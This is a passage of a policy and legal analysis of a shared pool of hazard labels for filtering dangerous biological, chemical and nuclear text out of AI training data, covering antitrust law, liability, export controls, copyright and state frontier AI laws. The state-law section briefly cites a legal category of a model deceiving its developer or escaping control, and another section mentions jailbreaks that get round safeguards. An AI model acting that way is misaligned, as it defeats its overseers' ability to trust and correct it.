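Whoever ran the pool would need admission rules that applicants could read in advance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends criteria that are transparent, defensible and consistently applied, with stricter checks for riskier tools. A small laboratory might only have to prove its identity to use a test set, but would have to show it had secure storage before receiving labels.

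The custodian could also grant exceptions. SecureDNA lets a laboratory's biosafety officer approve particular pathogens in advance. The system then accepts the laboratory's orders for them and notifies the people responsible. A developer making a model for vaccine researchers could get similar permission to keep virology papers that the filter would normally remove.

Audits should cover the custodian as well as its users. The custodian could log every request, look for unusual downloads, and plant fake records that no legitimate user would need to open. Outside specialists should test its security, and they need accurate documentation to do so. Sherman and colleagues had to work out parts of SecureDNA's protocol from the source code because the written descriptions were inadequate. A receipt like SecureDNA's would help auditors check that a developer had screened its text with the current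 filter, though it couldn't prove that the developer then trained on the filtered text.

For **appeals**, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend fixed deadlines and an independent body to hear complaints. They cite the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees controlling access to genetic data can take months to decide. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and it is difficult or impossible to challenge them. A developer appealing against what a filter removed would need an answer before it started training.

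Researchers should also be able to appeal when a filter removes their papers, but most would never know it had happened. If the custodian let anyone ask about any paper, the public could find out which papers the filter removes. The custodian could instead let journals and scientific societies challenge how the filter treats a whole subject, and have independent reviewers examine the individual papers in private.

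The custodian should number its updates and tell members what changed, so they know which version each model used. Some updates should remove restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because rapid sharing then has large benefits for public health. A filter would need a similar exception. But a model trained before the outbreak would still lack the information, so its developer would have to supply it through further training or a search tool.

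Members also need to agree on withdrawal before they contribute anything. If a company leaves and withdraws its labels, the custodian can delete them, but the classifier will still reflect them until someone trains a new one. If the custodian scores text centrally, it can cut off a member that breaks the rules, but if members download the classifier's weights, it can't retrieve them. The custodian should also name in advance a successor that meets the same security standards, or plan how to destroy the labels, in case it has to close.

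## Does competition law stand in the way?

A custodian of hazard labels would bring rival companies into a lasting arrangement, and such arrangements are suspect under American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Whether sharing a filter violates it depends mostly on what else the companies agree to do.

Courts usually apply one of two tests, as Felstead explains. They treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as unlawful in themselves ("per se"), and companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Both the government and private plaintiffs can sue, and private plaintiffs who win normally collect three times their losses.

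Safety is an awkward argument under the rule of reason, because courts count only benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the argument assumed that competition itself was harmful. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August 2026, warns that public safety arguments for restraints still do badly. Developers would do better to argue that pooled labels produce more accurate filters and make it cheaper for small companies to enter the market.

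### Four ways of sharing a filter

A developer that publishes its classifier without consulting anyone takes little antitrust risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Rivals can download the classifier, and each decides separately whether to use it. The risk would be greater if the developers had privately agreed beforehand to all adopt it.

Rivals that exchange labels through a neutral body have an agreement, but a court would probably judge it by the rule of reason. The members could point to the savings and better filters that pooling can bring, and they would still build and price their own models. Members might stop competing on filtering, but that loss seems small while developers disclose too little for customers to compare their filters. Commercial information sent with the labels could do more harm. A neutral body can remove it, but using an intermediary doesn't by itself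 make an exchange lawful. For example, companies that share planned prices through a trade association can still be fixing prices.

The risk rises sharply if members also promise to train only on data that passes a common filter. A drug company that wanted a model with thorough knowledge of virology could not buy one from any member. A court might see the promise as a joint limit on output or quality, and limits on output are a classic restraint of trade. Courts don't automatically condemn every industry standard, so the rule of reason might still apply. But the members would have to explain how the promise helped competition when each of them could already use the shared filter without it, and its main advantage is that it would stop them from competing for customers by filtering less.

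A safer arrangement would be for the neutral body to publish the filter with a recommended threshold and let each developer decide alone whether to follow it. Developers could still announce what they had removed, and customers could take that into account. But nothing would stop a developer from ignoring the filter.

Members that jointly deny the filter to a competitor could be sued for running a boycott. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had refused its burner a seal of approval, and that the association's members then refused to supply gas for it. The manufacturer said the tests were not objective and its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member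 as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed.

A filter pool could move from one of these situations to the other. At first, an excluded developer could build its own filter or do without one. If large customers or regulators came to expect the shared filter, a developer without it might be unable to compete. The pool could still turn away applicants that lack secure storage, but it could defend those refusals more easily if it offered an appeal and kept applicants' competitors out of the decision. High fees could also exclude small developers, who most need shared tools.

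### Which details should stay out of the pool?

Exchanging labels can accidentally reveal a developer's commercial plans. If a developer asks the pool for more labelled examples in Korean by March, its rivals learn that it has collected a lot of Korean text and will probably start training in the spring. A law-firm review on Mondaq warns that discussions of release timing, spending on training and the pace of innovation may bear on output and strategy, which brings them closer to what competition law forbids.

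The pool doesn't need most of this information. The table suggests how members could leave it out.

| What a member might send | What rivals could infer | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that its filter missed | Which books, journals or websites are in its corpus | Examples without their source, mixed with other members' |
| Error rates on its own corpus | The corpus's languages and subjects | Error rates on the shared test set |
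| A deadline for new labels | When its next training run starts | Label updates on a fixed timetable |
| A large order for hosted scoring | The size of its corpus | An order that only the custodian sees |
| Subjects it has chosen not to filter | A planned product, such as a model for biologists | No report to other members |

Removing a document's source won't always hide where it came from, since anyone can search for a distinctive passage. The custodian could hold back examples from unpublished or licensed collections and use them only to train the shared classifier. Members could also send safety researchers to the pool's meetings instead of product planners, and have a lawyer approve the agenda.

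### Rules that already protect some sharing

Companies once had similar worries about sharing information on cyber attacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal competition law, found that some companies hesitated to share it because their advisers had warned them about competition law. The agencies said in a joint statement that the law was not, and should not be, a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement distinguished technical information, such as the signatures of known threats and measures against them, from information about prices, customers, costs and strategic plans. Hazard labels are also technical, but they are not cyber threat information and the statement doesn't mention them.

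A statement about how federal agencies intend to enforce the law can't stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing. Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which private companies don't violate competition law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other, for cybersecurity purposes. The Act also protects them from other lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. Just Security says the Act may have changed little about what was lawful, but made the law much clearer.

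The Act is a poor basis for a filter pool. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that its wording already covers relevant safety research, but Just Security concludes that the Act doesn't cover the new risks from AI. The argument for coverage is stronger for a jailbreak, which gets round a safeguard on a computer system, than for a paper about a pathogen, which is neither an attack on a computer nor a defence against one.

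The Act is also temporary. Congress let it lapse when its original term ended in September 2025, then revived it for a limited period. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, treated the protection for cyber sharing as current law in July 2026. A company relying on the Act later would have to check that it was still in force.

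The National Cooperative Research and Production Act suits a pool better. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses. Its definition of a joint venture includes experiments, prototype testing, and the collection and exchange of research information, so a project to label documents and test classifiers might well qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it probably wouldn't protect a promise to train only on filtered data.

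Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review of a specific plan before they carry it out, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security objects that these procedures often take months, and that researchers who have found an urgent problem seldom have the formal contract that the joint venture law requires.

That objection is persuasive for a newly discovered jailbreak but much weaker for hazard labels. A pool would need contracts anyway, to settle who stores the labels, who may see them and what happens when a member leaves. Developers also assemble a new training corpus only occasionally. A review lasting several months would delay the pool's start, but members wouldn't need another for each batch of labels they shared.

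There is now less general guidance. In 2000 the two agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that these relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among those that urged the agencies to cover AI security in it.

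### Do companies need more protection?

Supporters of an exemption argue that legal uncertainty discourages safety sharing, even if most of it is lawful. Company lawyers have to judge each exchange on its facts, and a busy researcher may give up before asking for permission. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' concerns are a central reason companies don't collaborate more. The article quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour (a rule that protects defined conduct from legal action), these lawyers were unlikely to allow significant cooperation between ordinary employees. Start-ups have even less time and money for legal reviews.

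The published examples suggest that competition law may discourage AI companies from sharing safety information. Meserole told Congress that the Frontier Model Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify unauthorised distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been why OpenAI and Anthropic used only publicly released models when they evaluated each other's in 2025. But companies also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models to themselves. None of these accounts mentions an enforcement case against AI companies for sharing safety information, or a filter exchange that lawyers stopped. The Just Security article also comes from an organisation with a stake in the matter, the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the exemption now before Congress.

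OpenAI weakened the case for an exemption in September 2026, when its policy chief, Lehane, said the company didn't need one. He compared AI companies working together on safety to airlines doing the same. On the same day, according to NDTV Profit, Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that asked for an exemption. He thought they wanted barriers to protect their business from challengers, which he called "moat digging".

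His suspicion isn't unreasonable when applied to filters. If the largest developers wrote a filter standard, persuaded the government to require it and controlled access to the labels, newcomers would have to accept their terms. An exemption would remove one of the newcomers' remedies. Ferguson's earlier vote to keep the collaboration guidelines suggests he may be less hostile to guidance than to an exemption.

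Other officials have been more welcoming, though they don't support an exemption either. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said anyone at a frontier developer who had a concern "would get a meeting". He also alluded to the 2014 cybersecurity statement, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

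The two sides are therefore fairly close on exchanging hazard labels. Just Security accepts that current law presumably allows some sharing of information about AI risks, so they disagree mainly about how sure a company needs to be that sharing is legal. A new statement that named training data filters would probably reassure many company lawyers about federal enforcement. It would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, although Mondaq notes that courts may find such guidance persuasive. Only Congress can provide firmer protection, because agencies can only interpret existing exemptions.

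### Sharing labels is not the same as slowing down

Part of the officials' suspicion concerns a different proposal. Three days before Ferguson spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems. One company can slow its own work without breaking Section 1, but companies that agree to slow down together may be limiting output, even if safety is their only reason. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but also calls it one of the hard cases for competition law.

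A pool of hazard labels doesn't require anyone to delay a model. But it could if members agreed to postpone training until the next set of labels was ready, or to release nothing until every member's filter had passed a shared test. The pool can avoid this by issuing labels when they are ready and letting each developer train when it likes. If the companies also want to discuss a slowdown, they should do so separately and take separate legal advice, because a dispute over the slowdown could otherwise endanger the exchange of labels.

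### The Banks–Schiff exemption

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), the main proposal in Congress, would protect both information sharing and agreements to delay or limit AI development, though press reports have described it as a narrow exemption for sharing information. It comes from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat.

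Its provision on sharing fits a filter pool well. Companies could exchange information or "assistance" related to specified AI security risks, and assistance includes software and data. One of the risks is that AI could substantially help someone develop or use a CBRN weapon, and the definition applies during training as well as after release. Labels, classifiers and test sets could therefore all qualify. The U.S. Senate bill sets these conditions:

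- The companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk. No more than an insubstantial part of what they do may serve another purpose.
- A recipient must use the material for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.
- If someone sues, the companies must prove that they met the requirements on good faith and purpose.

A developer that joined mainly to save money on experts might struggle to prove an exclusive purpose, and one that used the pool's labels to build a commercial biology model would lose the protection. The sharing provision also doesn't permit boycotts, so it wouldn't protect members that shut out a rival. It doesn't permit exchanges of price or cost information either. That rule is probably aimed at the costs of the companies' products, but members dividing up the pool's expenses would want a lawyer to confirm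 this.

A promise to train only on filtered data would probably have to rely on the provision on delays, which also covers other limits on development or training. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, describing the risk and the scope of the limit, but they would not need its approval. The government could still ask a court to stop them if it showed that their actions were likely to increase AI security risks overall. An excluded rival might use the same argument to persuade officials to act, for instance by showing that a common filter had left every model with the same gap.

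The separate bill of 23 July gives companies more protection than the first version of the proposal, which Schiff and Banks filed on 13 July as an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). For delays, the amendment would have protected only exchanges of information or assistance to coordinate a strategy, while the bill also protects agreements themselves. The amendment would also have let the Attorney General remove the protection by deciding that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Under the bill, companies lose the protection only if they fail to prove their defence or the government shows a court that the collaboration would increase the risks.

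The separate bill, the U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), was introduced on the same day and has sponsors from both parties, six Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the House Judiciary Committee.

Accounts of what happened to the amendment differ. When the senators filed it, the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote but not adopted. In mid-September NDTV Profit cited an unnamed person who said the proposal had been added to an annual defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The House and Senate negotiate a final defence bill from their own versions, so a provision in one version can still be dropped.

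The leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described continuing efforts to add chip export restrictions to it. The exemption's place in the final bill was therefore still unsettled. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the whole bill's future as uncertain because Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

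If the final bill leaves the exemption out, the separate bills will expire with the current Congress in early January and the sponsors will have to start again. They may find more interest next time, because two of the House sponsors, George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety that plans to help write AI bills.

### European rules on exchanging information

An American exemption wouldn't protect developers from EU competition law, which applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the EU market. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated practices that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Exchanging information can break this rule even if the companies never agree on what to do with it. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting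 between competitors could be enough to break it. Courts presume that a company that stays in the market uses what it learned, unless the company proves otherwise.

The legal risk depends mainly on whether the information is commercially sensitive, meaning that it makes a rival's future conduct easier to predict. Rivals can learn little from hazard labels alone about what a developer will charge or when it will release a model. They could learn a great deal from training plans and release dates, so the precautions in the table above would matter in Europe too. The European Commission suggests in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors that companies can reduce the risk by having an independent trustee or a restricted "clean team" handle sensitive data. A custodian could do this work, as long as it didn't pass the sensitive details on to the members.

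Companies can justify an agreement that restricts competition under Article 101(3) if it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary, and doesn't eliminate competition. The members of a pool would have a reasonable argument if one contributed chemical examples and another biological ones. Felstead quotes the EU's view that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". The EU also exempts some research agreements automatically, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, which a pool of the leading developers would probably exceed.

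The 2023 guidelines also treat industry standards favourably if anyone affected can take part, the process is transparent, access is on fair terms, and nobody has to comply. A published filter that developers are free to ignore could meet those conditions. If developers promised each other to train only on filtered data, they would fail the last condition, so they would have to rely on Article 101(3) and prove that the filter would not work well enough without the promise.

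## Who answers for a filter that fails or data that leaks?

A pool that complies with competition law can still harm people. Its filter might miss a document that later helps an attacker, or remove text about a field of medicine that a user needed, and a member might leak the labels. No court appears to have ruled on such a case, so lawyers would have to argue from general rules and cases about other products. Holland & Knight, a law firm, lists liability, trade secrets, export controls and private lawsuits among the risks for AI companies that agree to slow down together, and a filter pool would face the same risks.

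In the United States, victims would probably sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused an injury for which courts award damages. A company can acquire this duty by volunteering for a safety task. Many state courts hold that anyone who takes on a service they should recognise as necessary to protect other people must perform it with reasonable care. The provider is liable for physical harm if its carelessness increased the danger, if it had taken over someone else's duty to the victims, or if someone relied on it. A custodian could owe this duty even if it provided its filter for free.

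Product liability depends more on the product than on the seller's conduct. The claimant must show a defect, such as a missing warning or a design less safe than a practical alternative. Courts have not settled whether information and software count as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product claim over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app. New EU rules, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but exempt free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A non-profit's free filter might be exempt, but a commercial model trained with it would not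 be.

| Party | Filter misses hazardous text | Filter removes medicine | Recipient leaks labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's maker | Possible duty if developers relied on it | Weak, unless it hid known errors | Usually a victim |
| Custodian | Possible duty for any testing it took on | Weak, unless it withheld error reports | Duty to vet members and secure the data |
| Developer | Main defendant | Main defendant, often under a contract | Main defendant if it leaked the labels |
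| Misuser | Liable, but seldom able to pay | None | Liable for theft or an attack, if found |

### When a missed document helps an attacker

Victims seldom recover much money from a terrorist, so they would probably sue the developer. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the buildings' owner sued the makers of the fertiliser that the bombers had turned into explosives. The owner argued that a known additive would have made the fertiliser harder to detonate. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the makers had no duty to prevent the bombing and had not legally caused it.

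A hazard filter is rather like that additive. But a developer that runs one can hardly claim it didn't foresee misuse, since the filter is meant to prevent it. Courts also often refuse to let a defendant blame a criminal when the defendant's conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime.

According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, a California law in force since January 2026 stops businesses from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still blame other people. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly lets large developers argue that another person or factor was responsible. A developer might blame the filter's maker, who could reply that the developer chose the threshold and knew its own corpus.

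The victims' case is weakest on causation. They would have to show that the model learned the crucial fact from the missed document and gave it to the attacker, who wouldn't otherwise have found it. They would also have to show that a careful developer would more likely than not have caught the document.

They might argue that the developer should have added a second filter. In the earlier illustration, a fully independent second filter caught 90% of the hazardous documents that the first missed, so it would probably have caught the document that mattered. If the filters' misses had a correlation of 0.5, the second filter would have caught only 45%. It would more likely than not have missed that document, and the argument would fail on those figures alone. If several missed documents contained the same fact, the second filter would have had to catch them all.

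### When the filter removes a field of medicine

A drug company that buys a model and finds that it lacks knowledge of virology loses money, but American courts generally don't award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial. The company would have to rely on its contract with the developer, which may limit what the developer has to pay. It would probably have no contract with the filter's maker or the custodian.

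A patient injured because a doctor relied on the model has a better claim, since the harm is physical. The developer would argue that the doctor should have checked the answer. The patient would also have to prove that an unfiltered model would have answered correctly. O'Brien and colleagues could test this because they trained models with and without filtering, but a commercial developer is unlikely to have an unfiltered copy of its product.

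It may be easier to prove that the developer failed to warn doctors. If an error report had shown that the filter removed much of a medical subject, the developer could have mentioned this in the model's documentation with almost no effort. A custodian that received the report and didn't pass it on could also be held liable.

### When a recipient leaks the labels

A contributor can sue the member that leaked its labels for breach of contract without proving carelessness. The contributor may struggle to prove how much it lost, so the members could agree in advance on a reasonable sum for damages.

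If ten members hold copies, the contributor also has to find out which of them leaked the filter. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards a companion, who was injured, and nobody knew whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. A court might not apply that rule to the ten members, because both hunters had been careless and nine of the members may have done nothing wrong. Access logs and a different hidden mark in each copy would therefore be useful evidence.

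Victims of a later attack would have a harder case. The defendant would argue that the papers were already public and the attacker could have found them anyway. The victims could answer that the labels saved the attacker the expert work of choosing among thousands of papers. O'Brien and colleagues think this work may be the main obstacle. The victims could also sue the custodian if it had admitted a member without checking its security.

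Suing a government custodian is harder. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government over its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. That exclusion might cover an agency's choice of what to label, though probably not an employee's carelessness with a password.

### Does sharing make a company easier to sue?

A company's lawyers might object that error reports create evidence. People who sue after an attack can demand relevant documents, and a report that the filter missed a weapons topic would show that the company knew of the hazard. If it had released the model anyway, a jury might also award punitive damages. If the company shares the report, every recipient might later have to explain what it knew. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear legal liability.

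But this is mostly an objection to testing filters, since claimants could demand the company's copy of the report whether or not the company had shared it. A company that avoids testing could still be liable, because negligence covers risks that a reasonable developer should have discovered. A federal rule of evidence bars claimants from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove earlier carelessness, but it doesn't protect a report that the company wrote before the accident and ignored.

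Refusing an available filter has its own legal risk. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm. They had no working radios on which to hear the weather forecast, and few tug companies supplied them. Judge Learned Hand nevertheless held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. He later suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. For a filter, the comparison is

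B < ΔP × L

where B is the burden of filtering, ΔP is how much filtering reduces the probability of an attack, and L is the loss that the attack would cause. A pool reduces B because the developer no longer has to pay for its own labels, and L could be enormous. But B also includes any useful medicine that the model doesn't learn, and nobody has good evidence of ΔP for the largest models.

Today, a developer of a closed model could probably defend relying on screening and monitoring instead of the shared filter. The developer of a leading open-weight model would find it harder to defend going without the filter, because it has few other safeguards. Refusing will be harder for both to justify if most of their competitors adopt the filter. A small developer that the pool had turned away would have a better excuse than one that never applied.

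### Export controls and nuclear secrecy

US export regulations cover unpublished technology for making certain pathogens, toxins, chemicals and nuclear equipment. A company may need a licence to send this technology abroad or to show it to a foreign employee in the United States, because showing it counts as an export to that employee's country. The rule on foreign employees does not cover permanent residents. Published information is exempt, so a labeller can send a journal paper to a colleague anywhere.

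An expert's private note on how to get a difficult step in that paper to work may need a licence. A bare "hazardous" mark probably reveals too little technology to need one. The pool could ask the Commerce Department to classify its material before sharing it, and give foreign staff access only to what the department had cleared. Weapons technology and civilian nuclear technology come under separate regulations, so the pool would have to check those too.

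Export rules can also change suddenly. The 2026 controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, according to Just Security. Spencer Fane, another law firm, advises companies to state in their contracts who bears the risk of future controls. A pool with foreign members could agree beforehand on how to suspend their access and whether to refund their fees.

Nuclear secrecy is stricter, because the "born secret" rule can apply to work a private person does entirely from public sources. In 1979 the US government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no access to classified material. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

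A private team that collected and explained public documents about nuclear weapons could have the same problem. If officials contributed labels, Executive Order 13526 (2009) might also apply. It lets the government classify a compilation of unclassified items that together reveal something sensitive they don't reveal separately. A pool would be wise to leave detailed nuclear labels to the Department of Energy, and to have the department's staff check even a collection of public sources.

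### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright doesn't cover the facts in a scientific paper, but it usually covers the wording. A developer that copied papers to train a classifier would probably rely on fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), a federal appeals court accepted this defence from a plagiarism-detection company that had stored students' essays to compare with later ones. A hazard classifier also uses texts to recognise other texts, and it doesn't substitute for reading the papers.

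The fair use defence is weaker if the pool sends complete papers to ten companies that would otherwise have paid for them. How a company obtained its copies may also matter. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims about books from pirate libraries, although the judge had ruled that training on books was fair use.

Members could avoid much of the copyright risk by sharing only labels and each paper's reference number, and obtaining the papers separately. But a list of references would be as useful to an attacker as the papers, so members would have to guard it as carefully. Sharing references would also work less well for web pages, which can change or disappear.

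A collection of public documents can be a trade secret if the selection is valuable because competitors don't know it, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A contributor can share its labels under a confidentiality agreement without losing this protection, but a public leak usually ends it. Lathrop GPM's *Navigating AI Ownership in Commercial and IP License Agreements* notes that companies have to balance protecting such secrets against disclosure laws such as California's AB 2013. That law requires a general summary of a generative model's training data, including whether the developer cleaned the data and for what purpose. A developer may therefore have to say that it used a hazard filter, but the law doesn't require it to disclose the filter's labels.

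### Does sharing trigger a duty to report?

The Frontier Model Forum's warning about accidental reporting duties is relevant in any state that regulates frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
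| Report a critical safety incident within | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report an imminent danger to life within | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Sharing an error report would not normally trigger these duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the other two states use nearly the same definition. The first two are theft or alteration of a model's weights and loss of control over the model, if either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer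 in a way that materially increases such a risk. A gap in a filter fits none of these categories, and neither does a theft of labels, because labels are not model weights.

In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours a developer has to report an incident can run from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. After an attack, a message from another pool member could start that period. The developer would have to report the attack anyway, but sharing might make the report due sooner.

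Sometimes a developer might not have to report even an attack, because all three states exclude risks from information in a model's output if the same information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. Many documents that a filter should remove are public. But the developer probably couldn't rely on this exclusion if the model had combined facts from many papers into instructions that nobody had published.

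Other duties in these laws affect a pool more directly:

- **Public claims.** Developers may not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that knew from an error report that its filter had failed would find it hard to say in good faith that it had removed dangerous knowledge.
- **Published safety plans.** Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a framework promises that the company will use the shared filter, skipping it could lead to a penalty.
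- **Audits.** Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can see whatever they reasonably need, possibly including shared labels. The developer can make them read the material on its premises and forbid copying, so the pool's contracts should allow this.
- **Whistleblowers.** California forbids contracts that stop safety staff from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. A confidentiality agreement for the pool would need an exception for them.

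The Frontier Model Forum's concern is therefore largely addressed for now, but New York's new AI office may consider additional reporting requirements. The office could explicitly exempt good-faith error reports about filters that have caused no harm.

These laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so they don't cover most small developers or a custodian that trains no such model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, O'Brien and colleagues' models used about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than one four-thousandth of the threshold. Complying with any of the three laws does not by itself protect a developer from an ordinary negligence claim.

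### Contracts, insurance and legal protection

Companies can use contracts to decide who pays for which mistakes. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation* (2025) reports that sellers of AI agents may want to divide compliance duties according to who controls the training data, the deployment or the end use. In a filter pool, contributors could answer for deliberately false labels, the custodian for security, and each developer for its own threshold and tests.

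This division encourages care because each party pays for what it controls. A general promise not to sue each other would weaken that incentive. No contract between members can take away the rights of an attack's victims. A small developer's promise to reimburse the others, known as an indemnity, is also worth little if the developer can't pay.

Insurance would give victims a better chance of compensation. Insurers can encourage care by charging careless members more, inspecting their security and making them pay the first part of any loss. But insurers have no history of filter failures to base prices on, and a biological attack could cause losses far larger than any policy would cover. If every member pays the same premium, insurance gives them little extra reason to be careful.

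Legal protection can cover either the act of sharing or the harm that follows. The 2015 Act protects the act of sharing cyber threat information. The Banks–Schiff bill would also protect sharing, but only under competition law, and victims of an attack could still sue. American hospitals have a more suitable protection. Under a 2005 federal law, claimants generally can't use the safety reports that hospitals prepare for approved patient safety organisations, but can still use the original medical records. A similar rule for filters could protect a shared error report, but not the model's test results or the developer's decision to release the model. Companies would then lose little by sharing and would still have a reason to fix what they found.

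A broader shield would weaken that reason. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from the one that Illinois passed, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI supported the bill. In April it was still before the state senate, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

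Under that bill, a developer could carelessly misconfigure its filter and pay nothing to the victims of an attack. The bill might also discourage sharing, because a developer that ignored another company's warning would look more reckless than one that had never received it.

California's SB 813, as originally proposed, would have given developers a defence against certain civil claims if their systems had passed outside certification, according to Pillsbury. The law the governor signed in September 2026 creates a voluntary framework for independent assessments, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law. An assessment could be useful evidence that a developer had taken care, particularly if the assessors tested the filter on documents that weren't used to develop it.

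The federal government could also limit or share the cost. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security approve anti-terrorism technology, including software and services, and cap the seller's liability for terrorist attacks at an agreed amount of insurance. A hazard filter might qualify. The seller would have to show that the filter worked before being protected, but would then have less reason to improve it unless approval depended on regular tests.

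With a government indemnity, taxpayers would pay some or all of the damages. That could persuade a non-profit to act as custodian when no insurer would cover it, but a full indemnity would remove most of its financial incentive to be careful. The nuclear power industry has a better arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators buy private insurance and share larger losses through an industry fund, up to a limit. Because all may have to pay for one operator's accident, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. Members of a filter pool could share losses similarly, in proportion to their revenue, with the government paying only above a high limit and only if the pool had passed its security audits.
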